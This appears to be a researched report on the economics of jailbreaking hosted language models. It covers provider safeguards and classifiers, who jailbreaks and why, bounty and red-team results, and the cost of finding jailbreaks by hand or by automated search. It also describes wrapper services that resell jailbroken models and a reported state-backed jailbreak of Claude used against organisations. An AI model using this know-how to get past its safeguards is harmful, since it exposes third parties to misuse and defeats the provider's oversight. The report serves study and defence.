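# The Economics of Jailbreaking Language Models: Who Does It, Who Pays, and What Is Sold

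## What is a jailbreak, and what kind of good is it?

A jailbreak is an input, or a way of writing inputs, that gets a language model to do something its safeguards should refuse. It may be a block of text that anyone can copy or a technique that requires an expert. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or biological weapons. People have traded ways around those refusals since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some do it for fun, some for research or pay, and others because they want the forbidden output. A jailbreak is an economic good because it takes effort to find and is valuable to whoever has it. It is an unusual good, mostly because of how providers guard their models.

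### How providers guard a deployed model

Most people use a leading model over the internet, while the model stays on servers run by the provider or a cloud company. The provider can therefore protect it with several layers of safeguards, a term that covers refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, account bans and rules about who gets access.

Before releasing a model, the developer gives it refusal training, collecting human judgements of its answers and adjusting it until it tends to decline harmful requests. This works fairly well against people who simply ask. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, put forbidden questions to six models and found that the ones with this training resisted plain questions, but many jailbreaks still worked on them.

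A classifier is a separate AI system that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the system built by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A detector that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange. If it flags something suspicious, a stronger classifier that uses more compute checks both sides of the conversation and determines whether to block it. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to computing costs. The newer design adds about 1%.

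Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through, and the provider chooses which error it prefers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It made this "safety margin" much wider for Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, knowing that the extra refusals would annoy legitimate users.

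Monitoring mostly works after the fact. Staff and automated systems look for patterns of misuse across many conversations, and the provider can then close the accounts involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) draws on operations that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the investigators used what they learned to update the safeguards. A gentler option is to add instructions to the model in the middle of a conversation, which Anthropic can do when a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware. Some models are never released to the public. Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners.

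A jailbreak that works on the model may still fail at the classifier, and a user whose jailbreak gets past both may still lose their account the following week.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works across many different forbidden requests, while a narrow one works for only one or a few. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of an early universal jailbreak for ChatGPT that opened up answers on hacking, weapons and sexual content. Anthropic adds a milder category, the "minor" jailbreak, which gets a request past the classifiers but only inside the safety margin, where the request was probably harmless anyway.

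Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. CNAS grades universality by whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in a single domain, or across several domains. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks, tests universality with a set of harmful questions about biology. A "universal" jailbreak can thus be one that works on nearly everything a model would refuse, or on nearly everything it would refuse in one field. Readers can learn little from a report that somebody has "jailbroken" a new model unless they know how widely the jailbreak works.

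A universal jailbreak also has more potential buyers than a narrow one, which is useful only to the few people who want that particular output. The finder of a universal jailbreak doesn't need to know what each buyer wants, and the same buyer can reuse it for different requests.

### What people confuse with jailbreaking

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows the planter's wishes instead of its user's. Blue41, a group at the university KU Leuven, notes that people often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably although the concepts differ. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, a security vendor's guide, says that injection targets the application built around a model while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety training, a distinction it credits to the security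 researcher Simon Willison. The two overlap in practice. An attacker may use a jailbreak to get past an application's defences against injection, according to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, and in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) the company's threat analysts class one kind of jailbreaking as a simple form of prompt injection. For economic purposes, the useful distinction is who is harmed. Injection typically harms the person using the model, whereas in jailbreaking the user wants the forbidden output and any harm falls on third parties or the provider.

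Stolen access, often called LLMjacking, is the use of a model through hijacked accounts or keys that someone else pays for. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports cases in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. Using a stolen key does not jailbreak the model, because the refusal training is still in place, and generally the classifiers are too. The account's owner, not the thief, gets the bill and the ban. Theft and jailbreaking therefore complement each other, and an offender may want both.

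An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download. Anyone running a copy can alter it to remove its refusals, and no provider can see what they do with it afterward. Some open models hardly need altering. Dolly, an early one that Shen and colleagues tested, answered about 86% of forbidden questions without any jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, put open-weight models at about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Unlike jailbreaking a hosted model, altering a downloaded copy removes its refusals permanently. Open models also limit what a jailbreak can be worth, because nobody has much reason to pay for a way into a hosted model if a free one will do the same job.

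### Costly to find, cheap to copy

Finding a jailbreak takes labour and computing power, and often gets some of the finder's accounts banned. The finder bears this discovery cost once per jailbreak. The cost has risen for the better-defended models. Davies reports that the time testers needed to find a jailbreak for some of them rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The discovery cost is still not prohibitive, at least for experts. CNAS notes that the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026.

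Copying is another matter. A jailbreak is text, or a method that somebody can write down, and a second copy costs nothing to make. If the discovery cost is $D$, the number of successful uses is $N$, and each use also costs $c$ in failed attempts and replaced accounts, then the per-use cost is

$$\frac{D}{N} + c$$

If an expert spent $10,000 worth of time finding a jailbreak and used it ten times, the discovery cost would be $1,000 per use. If the jailbreak spread to ten thousand people who each used it once, the cost would be $1 per use. Safeguards that rely on making jailbreaks expensive to discover would protect well in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

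Sharing a jailbreak cannot reduce $c$, which can be large. Anthropic's proposed draft severity scale for jailbreaks scores the two parts separately. "Discoverability" is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the maximum score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. "Ease of weaponization" measures how much effort and skill an attacker who already has the recipe still needs to turn it into a working attack. A jailbreak that takes skilled prompting and many retries remains hard to use even after it becomes public. CNAS proposes a measure much like discoverability, called "diffusion", and distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a finished prompt. That distinction seems right, since a finished prompt contains more of the finder's skill.

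### Why a jailbreak perishes

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use leaves as much for the next. A jailbreak is non-rival, but only for a while, because heavy use gives the provider more chances to notice it and then block it for everybody. Similarly, one dose of an antibiotic doesn't use up the drug, but wide use breeds resistance that can make it ineffective. In the formula above, a larger $N$ spreads the discovery cost more thinly but also leaves less time for $N$ to grow.

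Providers have patched jailbreaks at very different speeds. Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. One of the most effective had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT in November 2023, the success rates of about 71% of the collected jailbreaks fell below 10%, but variants of the best ones still worked most of the time. In 2026 Anthropic responded much faster to a technique that researchers at Amazon had reported for Fable 5. Within three weeks of the model's release, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The US government had restricted the model because of that report, though, so this response was probably close to the fastest a provider can manage and not typical.

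A published jailbreak can stop working even if it has hardly been used, because providers read what people post. One stated aim of Anthropic's bounty programme is to give outsiders a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. A finder who wants a jailbreak to last therefore has reason to keep it secret and use it sparingly.

A jailbreak can also lose its value while still working, if the alternatives to it improve. Anthropic's draft scale illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have given an attacker something no other tool offered. The same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

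### Why a jailbreak is hard to sell

A buyer cannot judge a jailbreak without seeing it, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay for it. Economists call this problem, which affects information goods generally, Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow. It is worse for jailbreaks because the seller cannot turn to a court or a patent office, the product may stop working the day after the sale even if everyone acted in good faith, and a quick demonstration would hide differences in quality. In Anthropic's tests, some jailbreaking approaches cut a model's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to as low as 32%, so the buyer may get answers that the model would otherwise refuse to give, but from a much less capable model.

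One way to keep a jailbreak from being copied is to sell its use and keep the text secret. Wrapper services do this with a chatbot, sold under its own name, that passes customers' requests to someone else's model with added instructions. In February 2026, Google described one such service, Xanthorox, whose sellers claimed to have an independent model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Customers see only the answers, so they cannot tell what model they are paying for. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), a report in a Russian business newspaper, quotes experts who say that buyers on the dark web are overpaying for ordinary, safe models sold as special hacking AI.

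When a finder sells a jailbreak to the provider, the seller takes the risk instead of the buyer. Under a bounty, a company pays an outsider who reports a flaw. Anthropic, for example, offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The finder reveals everything first and trusts the company to pay, while the company judges the result at its sole discretion and binds the finder to secrecy. This can work because the company has a reputation to protect and expects to deal with more finders later, both of which are much less true of an anonymous seller on a forum.

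### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

The nearest familiar good is an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw in ordinary software. Like jailbreaks, exploits take a lot of work to find and little to copy, and they lose value when the vendor issues a patch. But an old exploit can keep working for years, because millions of machines need the patch and many of their owners are slow to install it. The provider of a hosted model changes its own system, so the fix applies to everyone at once.

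A second difference is that an exploit developer can buy the software and test in private, while someone developing a jailbreak for a hosted model has to send every attempt, including the failures, through the provider's servers. After spotting one offender's misuse of Gemini, for example, Google disabled the associated accounts and used its observations to strengthen both the classifiers and the model. Offenders have responded by making themselves harder to track. By May 2026, Google's analysts were describing professional middleware and automated sign-ups that gave offenders anonymous access and a steady supply of new accounts. The provider still receives every prompt, but it may not know which ones came from the same person.

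In a footnote to its account of the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic says that software vulnerabilities are generally "more straightforwardly discovered and patched" than jailbreaks. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines of code. A model learns what to refuse from training examples, and CNAS argues that the resulting boundary will always be imperfect somewhere. Blocking one technique may leave similar ones working, and blocking those too tends to catch harmless requests. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, flagged more harmless coding work than the previous one. So a provider can deliver a patch instantly but may struggle to write a good one, which is roughly the reverse of the situation with ordinary software.

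### A short chronology

People were sharing jailbreaks online by December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Branded criminal chatbots followed in 2023. Anthropic introduced its first strong classifiers in 2025, and Google says the underground market for illicit AI tools matured that year. By early 2026 sellers were offering wrapper services built on jailbroken commercial models, and Sysdig, a cloud security firm, had documented the resale of stolen model access for PayPal and cryptocurrency. In November Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) put the fraudulent cloud bills from such thefts in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

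## Who jailbreaks models, and what do they want?

Many ordinary users have tried to get around a chatbot's refusals, at least in a loose sense. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About a quarter (231) said they had tried to get an output that the chatbot had at first refused. (The paper reports 28% because its percentage leaves out some respondents.) Among people who had ever noticed a refusal, about two thirds had tried to get past one.

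Grosse and Ebert counted any attempt to overcome a built-in limit, whether or not it worked, which is much broader than what most specialists mean by jailbreaking. The 231 may therefore include people who reworded a question once. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" might be a better description of most of this behaviour. People gave three reasons about equally often: 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information, with many choosing more than one. But the questionnaire offered only those three reasons and a space for others, and people planning a fraud are unlikely to write that in a survey. The answers therefore provide some evidence about curiosity and information-seeking but almost none about crime.

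Sorting jailbreakers by what they gain is useful for economic analysis. Some do it out of curiosity or for status, some want sexual or violent fiction, and some have ordinary work that a safeguard wrongly blocks. Others do it for pay, crime or espionage. One person can belong to several of these groups.

### Curiosity, fun and status

The most detailed evidence on hobbyists comes from the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 who were openly trying to make language models misbehave. The researchers started with the most active people in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The participants included professors, students, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers labelled passages in almost 27 hours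 of recordings, then grouped the labels to explain what the participants were doing and why. Social scientists use this method, called grounded theory, to discover categories, not to estimate how common each one is.

Inie and colleagues identified five motives for jailbreaking models: curiosity, fun, concern about the harm models might do, professional interest and social credit. They rarely give exact counts, but they define "most" as more than 14 participants, "many" as 7 to 13 and "some" as 4 to 6. Most did it simply for fun. Many were also worried about harms, and many mentioned the attention they got online. One had reached 100,000 people with a single post. Some already did this work on a company's team, and another participant hoped to be hired to do it.

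Apart from the professionals, most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, or up to a day if they planned to write about it. One described getting absorbed for an hour or two in something he hadn't meant to try. The per-use formula counts the finder's time as part of the discovery cost, but for somebody who enjoys the search, that time is closer to recreation. A safeguard that makes the search longer will put off people who only want the output but might attract people who want a challenge, presumably up to a point. The seven expert hours that Davies reported for a well-defended model in 2025 were already more than most of these hobbyists spent on an attack.

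Hobbyists usually gain from publishing their jailbreaks because they want attention. If the provider then blocks a jailbreak, they lose little, since they never had much use for the forbidden output.

The interviews can't show that jailbreakers are generally harmless, because Inie and colleagues defined the activity they studied as non-malicious and recruited people who shared their results openly. They also acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to anything illegal. The sample was heavily male. Men were also overrepresented among jailbreakers in the UK survey, although gender didn't predict jailbreaking in Grosse and Ebert's regression.

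Sustained effort seems to be rare even among people who post jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that Shen and colleagues found sharing them, 79% did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and averaged nine jailbreaks each. These accounts made up under 4% of the total but posted about 18% of the jailbreaks.

### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known member of that persistent minority uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator. According to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny started in 2023 and by 2024 had jailbroken leading models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In May 2023 Pliny founded a community on Discord, a chat platform, where jailbreakers could work together. By December 2025, when Latent Space's podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* came out, Pliny was leading a group of 28 hackers who work openly and describe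 themselves as well-intentioned.

Pliny became famous for universal jailbreaks, the kind with the most potential buyers. Releasing them publicly gives up most of their sale value, but it has brought Pliny other rewards, including a donation from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It has also led to an account ban, which the provider later reversed. An anonymous offender could hardly count on a reversal.

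Money doesn't explain all jailbreaking. Pliny turned down a challenge in which Anthropic invited outsiders to attack its safeguards, and has argued for radical transparency and open-source security work. Pliny doesn't publish every jailbreak, however, and withheld one in July 2026. Pliny has done years of skilled work on jailbreaks without an obvious criminal motive, but one case can't establish how common that is, and most of the accounts that Shen and colleagues studied look nothing like Pliny's.

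### Sexual and violent fiction

In *WildChat*, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 6% of users' messages, and 88.5% of the flagged messages were sexual (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The conversations were collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish what they wrote and the replies.

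That figure includes people who asked for something sexual without using a jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues also counted uses of the seven most prominent jailbreaks in the same logs, which gives more direct evidence of what jailbreakers want. Three of the seven have names that advertise erotica or adult content, and these account for 66% of the 9,845 recorded uses. The most popular jailbreak was sent 3,903 times by 211 users, an average of more than 18 times each. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that users had often copied jailbreaks word for word from the internet.

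Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, used a language model to classify the 573,453 English conversations in the same collection. They found that 34% involved fiction, defined broadly to include role-play, and 10% were sexually explicit. About nine in ten of the explicit conversations also involved fiction. The classifier missed nearly a third of the explicit conversations in a sample the researchers labelled by hand, so the 10% figure may well be too low.

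Among users who asked for fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and some requested variations on the same story for months. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share of conversations fell from 34% to 7.1%. The share of users who wanted explicit material is probably also well below 10%.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to ordinary chatbot use. WildChat required no account, so users had none to lose by breaking the rules, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that the service may have attracted people who wanted to test the models' limits. They also point out that erotic content doesn't appear in recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps because the companies counted it under a broader category. Demand for erotica on mainstream services is probably lower than the WildChat data suggests but higher than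 the companies' published figures suggest.

More recent evidence comes from Reddit discussions of AI companions and role-play. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that sexual role-play was the main subject of less than 8% of posts about relationships with AI companions, while companionship and romance were each about six times as common. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier evidence. Some of these forums prohibit explicit material, and people may not want to discuss it with strangers, so sexual role-play could still make up a high share of private use. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) studied users of Character.AI, a role-play service that had tightened its restrictions, presumably because many of its users were minors. It found far more complaints about too little sexual content than about too much. These complaints show unmet demand, although many of the people complaining may never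 have tried a jailbreak.

These users want jailbreaks for repeated private enjoyment, so one that lasts for months is worth far more to them than a single answer. They put most of their work into the story. Gupta and colleagues found that users revised long, highly specific requests again and again but often copied the jailbreaks themselves. These users benefit when other people publish jailbreaks, but anyone with a working one of their own has reason to keep it secret.

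A provider could eliminate much of this demand by letting adults have the fiction they want. The companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, then reversed the decision after many users felt the removal as a real loss. People who want help with a crime can't expect the same concession.

It is much harder to estimate how many people jailbreak models to write violent fiction. One respondent to the UK survey reported trying to get past a refusal because a book needed a gory scene, which shows that the motive exists but not how common it is.

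### Work that a safeguard wrongly blocks

Another respondent said that the chatbot had misread a request and that "I was doing nothing wrong". For such a user, getting past the refusal is worth roughly the time it saves on the task. Most will presumably reword the request a few times, then try another model or do the work themselves. They have no audience to impress and little reason for secrecy, and complaining publicly might lead the provider to loosen the safeguard.

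In some higher-stakes jobs, people dispute whether the behaviour is a jailbreak at all. Willison quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who argued that the technique that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026 consisted of ordinary defensive requests.

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many jailbreakers belong in this group. The 120 survey respondents who wanted specific information must include some of them, but also some people the safeguard was right to refuse. Providers could get closer to an answer using their refusal logs, but they would still have to judge which refusals were mistakes. They probably can't do that reliably, since their safeguards made those mistakes in the first place.

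### Pay for testing

Company teams that attack their own models barely existed when Inie and colleagues did their interviews. Paid testing is now an ordinary part of releasing a model, and people do it as employees, as contractors or for bounties such as Anthropic's.

How people are paid affects how long they will keep looking for a jailbreak. A salaried tester is paid even for a week in which they find nothing, so they can continue long after a hobbyist would have lost interest. A bounty hunter risks earning nothing, so a rational one would weigh the size of the reward against the chance of winning it. Both usually have to keep their findings confidential, whereas academic researchers publish theirs to get credit and future funding.

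Testers are probably few compared with hobbyists, but they can affect the statistics. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public collections containing 2.2 million conversations. About 78,000 of those came from participants at two editions of DEF CON, a hacking conference. An analyst who attributed every attack in such data to an offender would wrongly include some testers who help defend the models.

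### Fraud, other crime and espionage

An offender wants a jailbreak for what the model's output makes possible. The jailbreak is worth the extra profit it brings over the next best way of doing the same job. A free open-weight model or a human writer may be good enough, which limits how much effort a sensible fraudster will spend. A fraudster who can use the same jailbreak against thousands of victims can justify more effort than one who needs a single document. Publishing the jailbreak is a bad idea for either of them, partly because it helps competitors, unless the offender now sells jailbreaks.

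In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had jailbroken Claude and used it to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. An intelligence service can pay staff to search for a jailbreak for weeks, and it doesn't need to be able to sell the information it steals. It has even more reason for secrecy than a fraudster, since a detected jailbreak may expose the whole operation. But it also has skilled staff and can run its own models, so it might pay less for a jailbreak than its budget suggests.

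The large conversation datasets are badly suited to finding either group. Several of the studies use Detoxify, which *ShareChat* (2025) describes as a tool that scores text for things like obscenity, threats and insults. It would probably rate a politely worded request for a phishing email as normal. Google and Anthropic publish accounts of criminal and state misuse, but these cover only operations that their investigators noticed, and presumably miss the most careful offenders.

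### Why the counts disagree

Published figures on how common jailbreaking is differ enormously, mainly because researchers count different things.

| What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly chatbot users in the UK who said they had tried to get past a refusal | about 25% | Grosse and Ebert |
| Accounts sharing prompts of any kind that shared at least one jailbreak | 11% | Shen and colleagues |
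| Publicly shared conversations with toxic text from the user | 6.8% to 9.7% | *ShareChat* |
| Conversations in six public collections with toxic text from the user | 5% | Creo and colleagues |
| WildChat users who sent one of the seven most prominent jailbreaks | at most 0.6% | Zhao and colleagues |

The highest figure is about 40 times the lowest. The survey covers any attempt a person has ever made with a chatbot, even just rewording a question. The WildChat figure covers seven texts on one website, so it misses everyone who wrote their own jailbreak or copied a less popular one.

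For the two toxicity figures, Creo and colleagues count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's text and the model's are toxic, and as a failed attempt if only the user's is. They use this definition because intent is hard to measure, but it counts a user who merely swears at a chatbot as a failed jailbreaker and treats someone who patiently extracts dangerous information in polite language as normal. They found that jailbreak attempts, defined this way, were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, and concluded that there is a practical ceiling on how sophisticated users' jailbreaks get. This conclusion seems too strong, because if many of the "attempts" are just crude messages or requests for erotica, they would look simple however sophisticated the real jailbreaks were. The result fits better with the more modest claim that most people who send such messages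 don't put much work into them.

Even within one dataset and under one definition, the results depend on whether we count uses or users. The three erotic jailbreaks account for about two thirds of all uses of the seven WildChat jailbreaks, but about 46% of users, while a single general-purpose jailbreak accounts for 41% of users. These user totals count anyone who tried several jailbreaks more than once. It is therefore fair to say that most uses were for erotica, but doubtful that most users mainly used jailbreaks for it.

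Jailbreaking can also be measured by the harm it causes, rather than by users or prompts, but none of these studies does this. If 1,000 people jailbroke a model, 999 to write stories and one to defraud 200 victims, crime would account for 0.1% of the users but nearly all of the victims. Its share of the prompts would be even smaller if the story writers were as prolific as the heaviest WildChat users. Most jailbreaking could therefore be harmless even if most of the harm comes from crime.

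Data are poorest on offenders and on people whose legitimate work gets blocked, and little better on paid testers who have agreed to secrecy. The WildChat logs that Gupta and colleagues analysed in 2026 end in spring 2024, and the UK survey took place that summer, so both predate the strong classifiers that Anthropic introduced in 2025. There are presumably still people who want erotica or a challenge, but much less is known about who still succeeds against the best-defended models. If success now takes hours of skilled work, casual users have probably dropped out first, and professionals, dedicated hobbyists and well-funded offenders would make up a larger share of the rest.

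## What does finding a jailbreak cost, and who pays?

The most useful figures on the effort needed to find a jailbreak come from the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose experts try to jailbreak leading models and record how long it takes. In tests for biological misuse, the two models that Davies compared, released six months apart, took them 10 minutes and more than 7 hours, a 40-fold rise. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the expert who attacked the first model used a publicly known flaw, while the second model required a new universal jailbreak. So the 10 minutes was mostly spent applying somebody else's discovery, and only the 7 hours includes the full time needed to find a jailbreak. If the expert had started from nothing both times, the ratio would presumably have been smaller. But offenders can use public material too, so the published ratio may still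 be the right one for them.

The time needed to find a jailbreak also varies widely by topic and provider. Davies says that his team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreaking the latest models took between about 30 minutes and about 5 hours, depending on the provider. Companies have put much of their defensive effort into biology, and the institute suggests that topics with few harmless uses may be easier to defend without hindering legitimate users. In 2025, a fraudster therefore probably needed much closer to 10 minutes than to 7 hours.

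In 2026 the published tests turned to cybersecurity. The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. For Fable 5, CNAS cites Anthropic's statement that the institute needed hours to jailbreak single exchanges and days to extend the jailbreak to longer work in which the model acts as an agent. An offender who wants a model to carry out an attack, and not just answer a question about one, would need the jailbreak that takes longer to develop. Kahn (2026) reports in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

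Models don't get much harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much companies invest in defences. A provider can therefore spend money to make jailbreaks more expensive to find on the topics it cares about.

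### Anthropic's 1,736 hours

Anthropic has the strongest result for the defence. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of the company's classifiers by offering outsiders bounties for universal jailbreaks. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from an unprotected model. A jailbreak was universal if it worked on all eight questions, and a "high-risk" flaw if it worked on more than five.

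| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Of which universal | Time the finders reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average (universal) |
| One classifier reading both sides of the exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours (universal) |
| Cheap classifier backed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average (high-risk) |
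| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours (high-risk) |

Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. This is a good result but limited evidence of improvement, because the final version also received the fewest attempts. Against the previous generation, participants found about one universal jailbreak per 174,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final version would have produced about 1.1 on average, and none roughly a third of the time. The high-risk flaws are somewhat better evidence of improvement, since participants found one and the old rate would have produced 3.7.

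These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, because one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and replaced half the questions before testing the last two versions. Still, a similar calculation gives a rough lower bound on the cost. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 1,736 hours implies, with 95% confidence, that each takes at least 580 hours on average. At $100 an hour, that would be at least $58,000.

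Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the third version in the table, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The times in the last column come only from people who succeeded. The person who found the one high-risk flaw in the final version reported 30 hours of work, or $3,000 at $100 an hour. But participants as a group spent 1,736 hours to find that flaw, or about $174,000 at the same rate. Someone deciding whether to start looking can't know they will succeed, so the second figure, adjusted for their skill, is usually the better guide.

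### Why an expert's hours are not an offender's hours

The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Its experts had tested more than 30 systems in two years, and the seven hours don't include that practice. Davies says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever the defences improve, which makes times from different years hard to compare. The team that jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours in 2026 was probably more skilled than the team that needed seven for another model in 2025, so the safeguards may have improved even though the times are similar.

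Testers also get help that offenders don't. Anthropic gave its participants sample questions, the rubrics for grading the answers and free access to the model. An offender has to pay for access, replace accounts that the provider closes, and judge the answers without a rubric. Someone who needs a chatbot's help with biology may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

Other differences favour the offender. A tester must get answers to a fixed set of questions from a particular model, whereas an offender only needs answers to their own questions and can choose whichever capable model is easiest to jailbreak. In Gray Swan's first public competition, in September 2024, contestants often jailbroke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day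 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

Finding a jailbreak can cost an offender almost nothing when one made for an earlier model still works. In May 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested.

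It is unclear how hard it is to learn to jailbreak models. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, and Matt Fredrikson, its chief executive, told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could probably become competent without years of experience. But he also said that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, partly because testing agents takes more technical work than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan needs to recruit testers, so it has some reason to make the field sound accessible.

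Expert hours are much better for comparing models than for estimating how long an offender would take. A model that takes experts 5 hours to jailbreak is very likely harder for offenders than one that takes 30 minutes, but an offender's own time could be much longer or shorter than either figure.

### The price of automated search

Automated search is lowering the cost of finding jailbreaks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. In July, FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated what an attacker with its search tools would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $24 for cyber requests and $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every field tested. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it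 was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of each query from the amount of text processed and the provider's usual charges. The estimate covers only the use of the model, not the labour of building the tools. FAR.AI's staff had already built those tools, but an offender without them would have to build or obtain them. FAR.AI says the estimates are not necessarily what anyone would pay on a market.

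The $14,000 figure is the cost of using FAR.AI's search, not of breaking the strongest models by any means. The UK institute had already found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, and had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges. The companies may have fixed those flaws before FAR.AI ran its tests, but experts can probably also find jailbreaks that this search misses. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and reports that for some models an expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

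More recent models still fail sometimes. In November 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the first success would take about 18 attempts on average against Gemini and 71 against GPT. But these rates are for single requests, so they are little help in estimating the cost of a universal jailbreak.

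### Who pays for the search

AI companies pay much of the cost of finding jailbreaks for their own models. They employ testers, pay bounties and give outsiders free access. They also hire firms such as Gray Swan, which runs private contests for vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements. Governments contribute through the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both of which tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers. FAR.AI also tested them. Academic and non-profit researchers mostly use their funders' money, and hobbyists use their own time.

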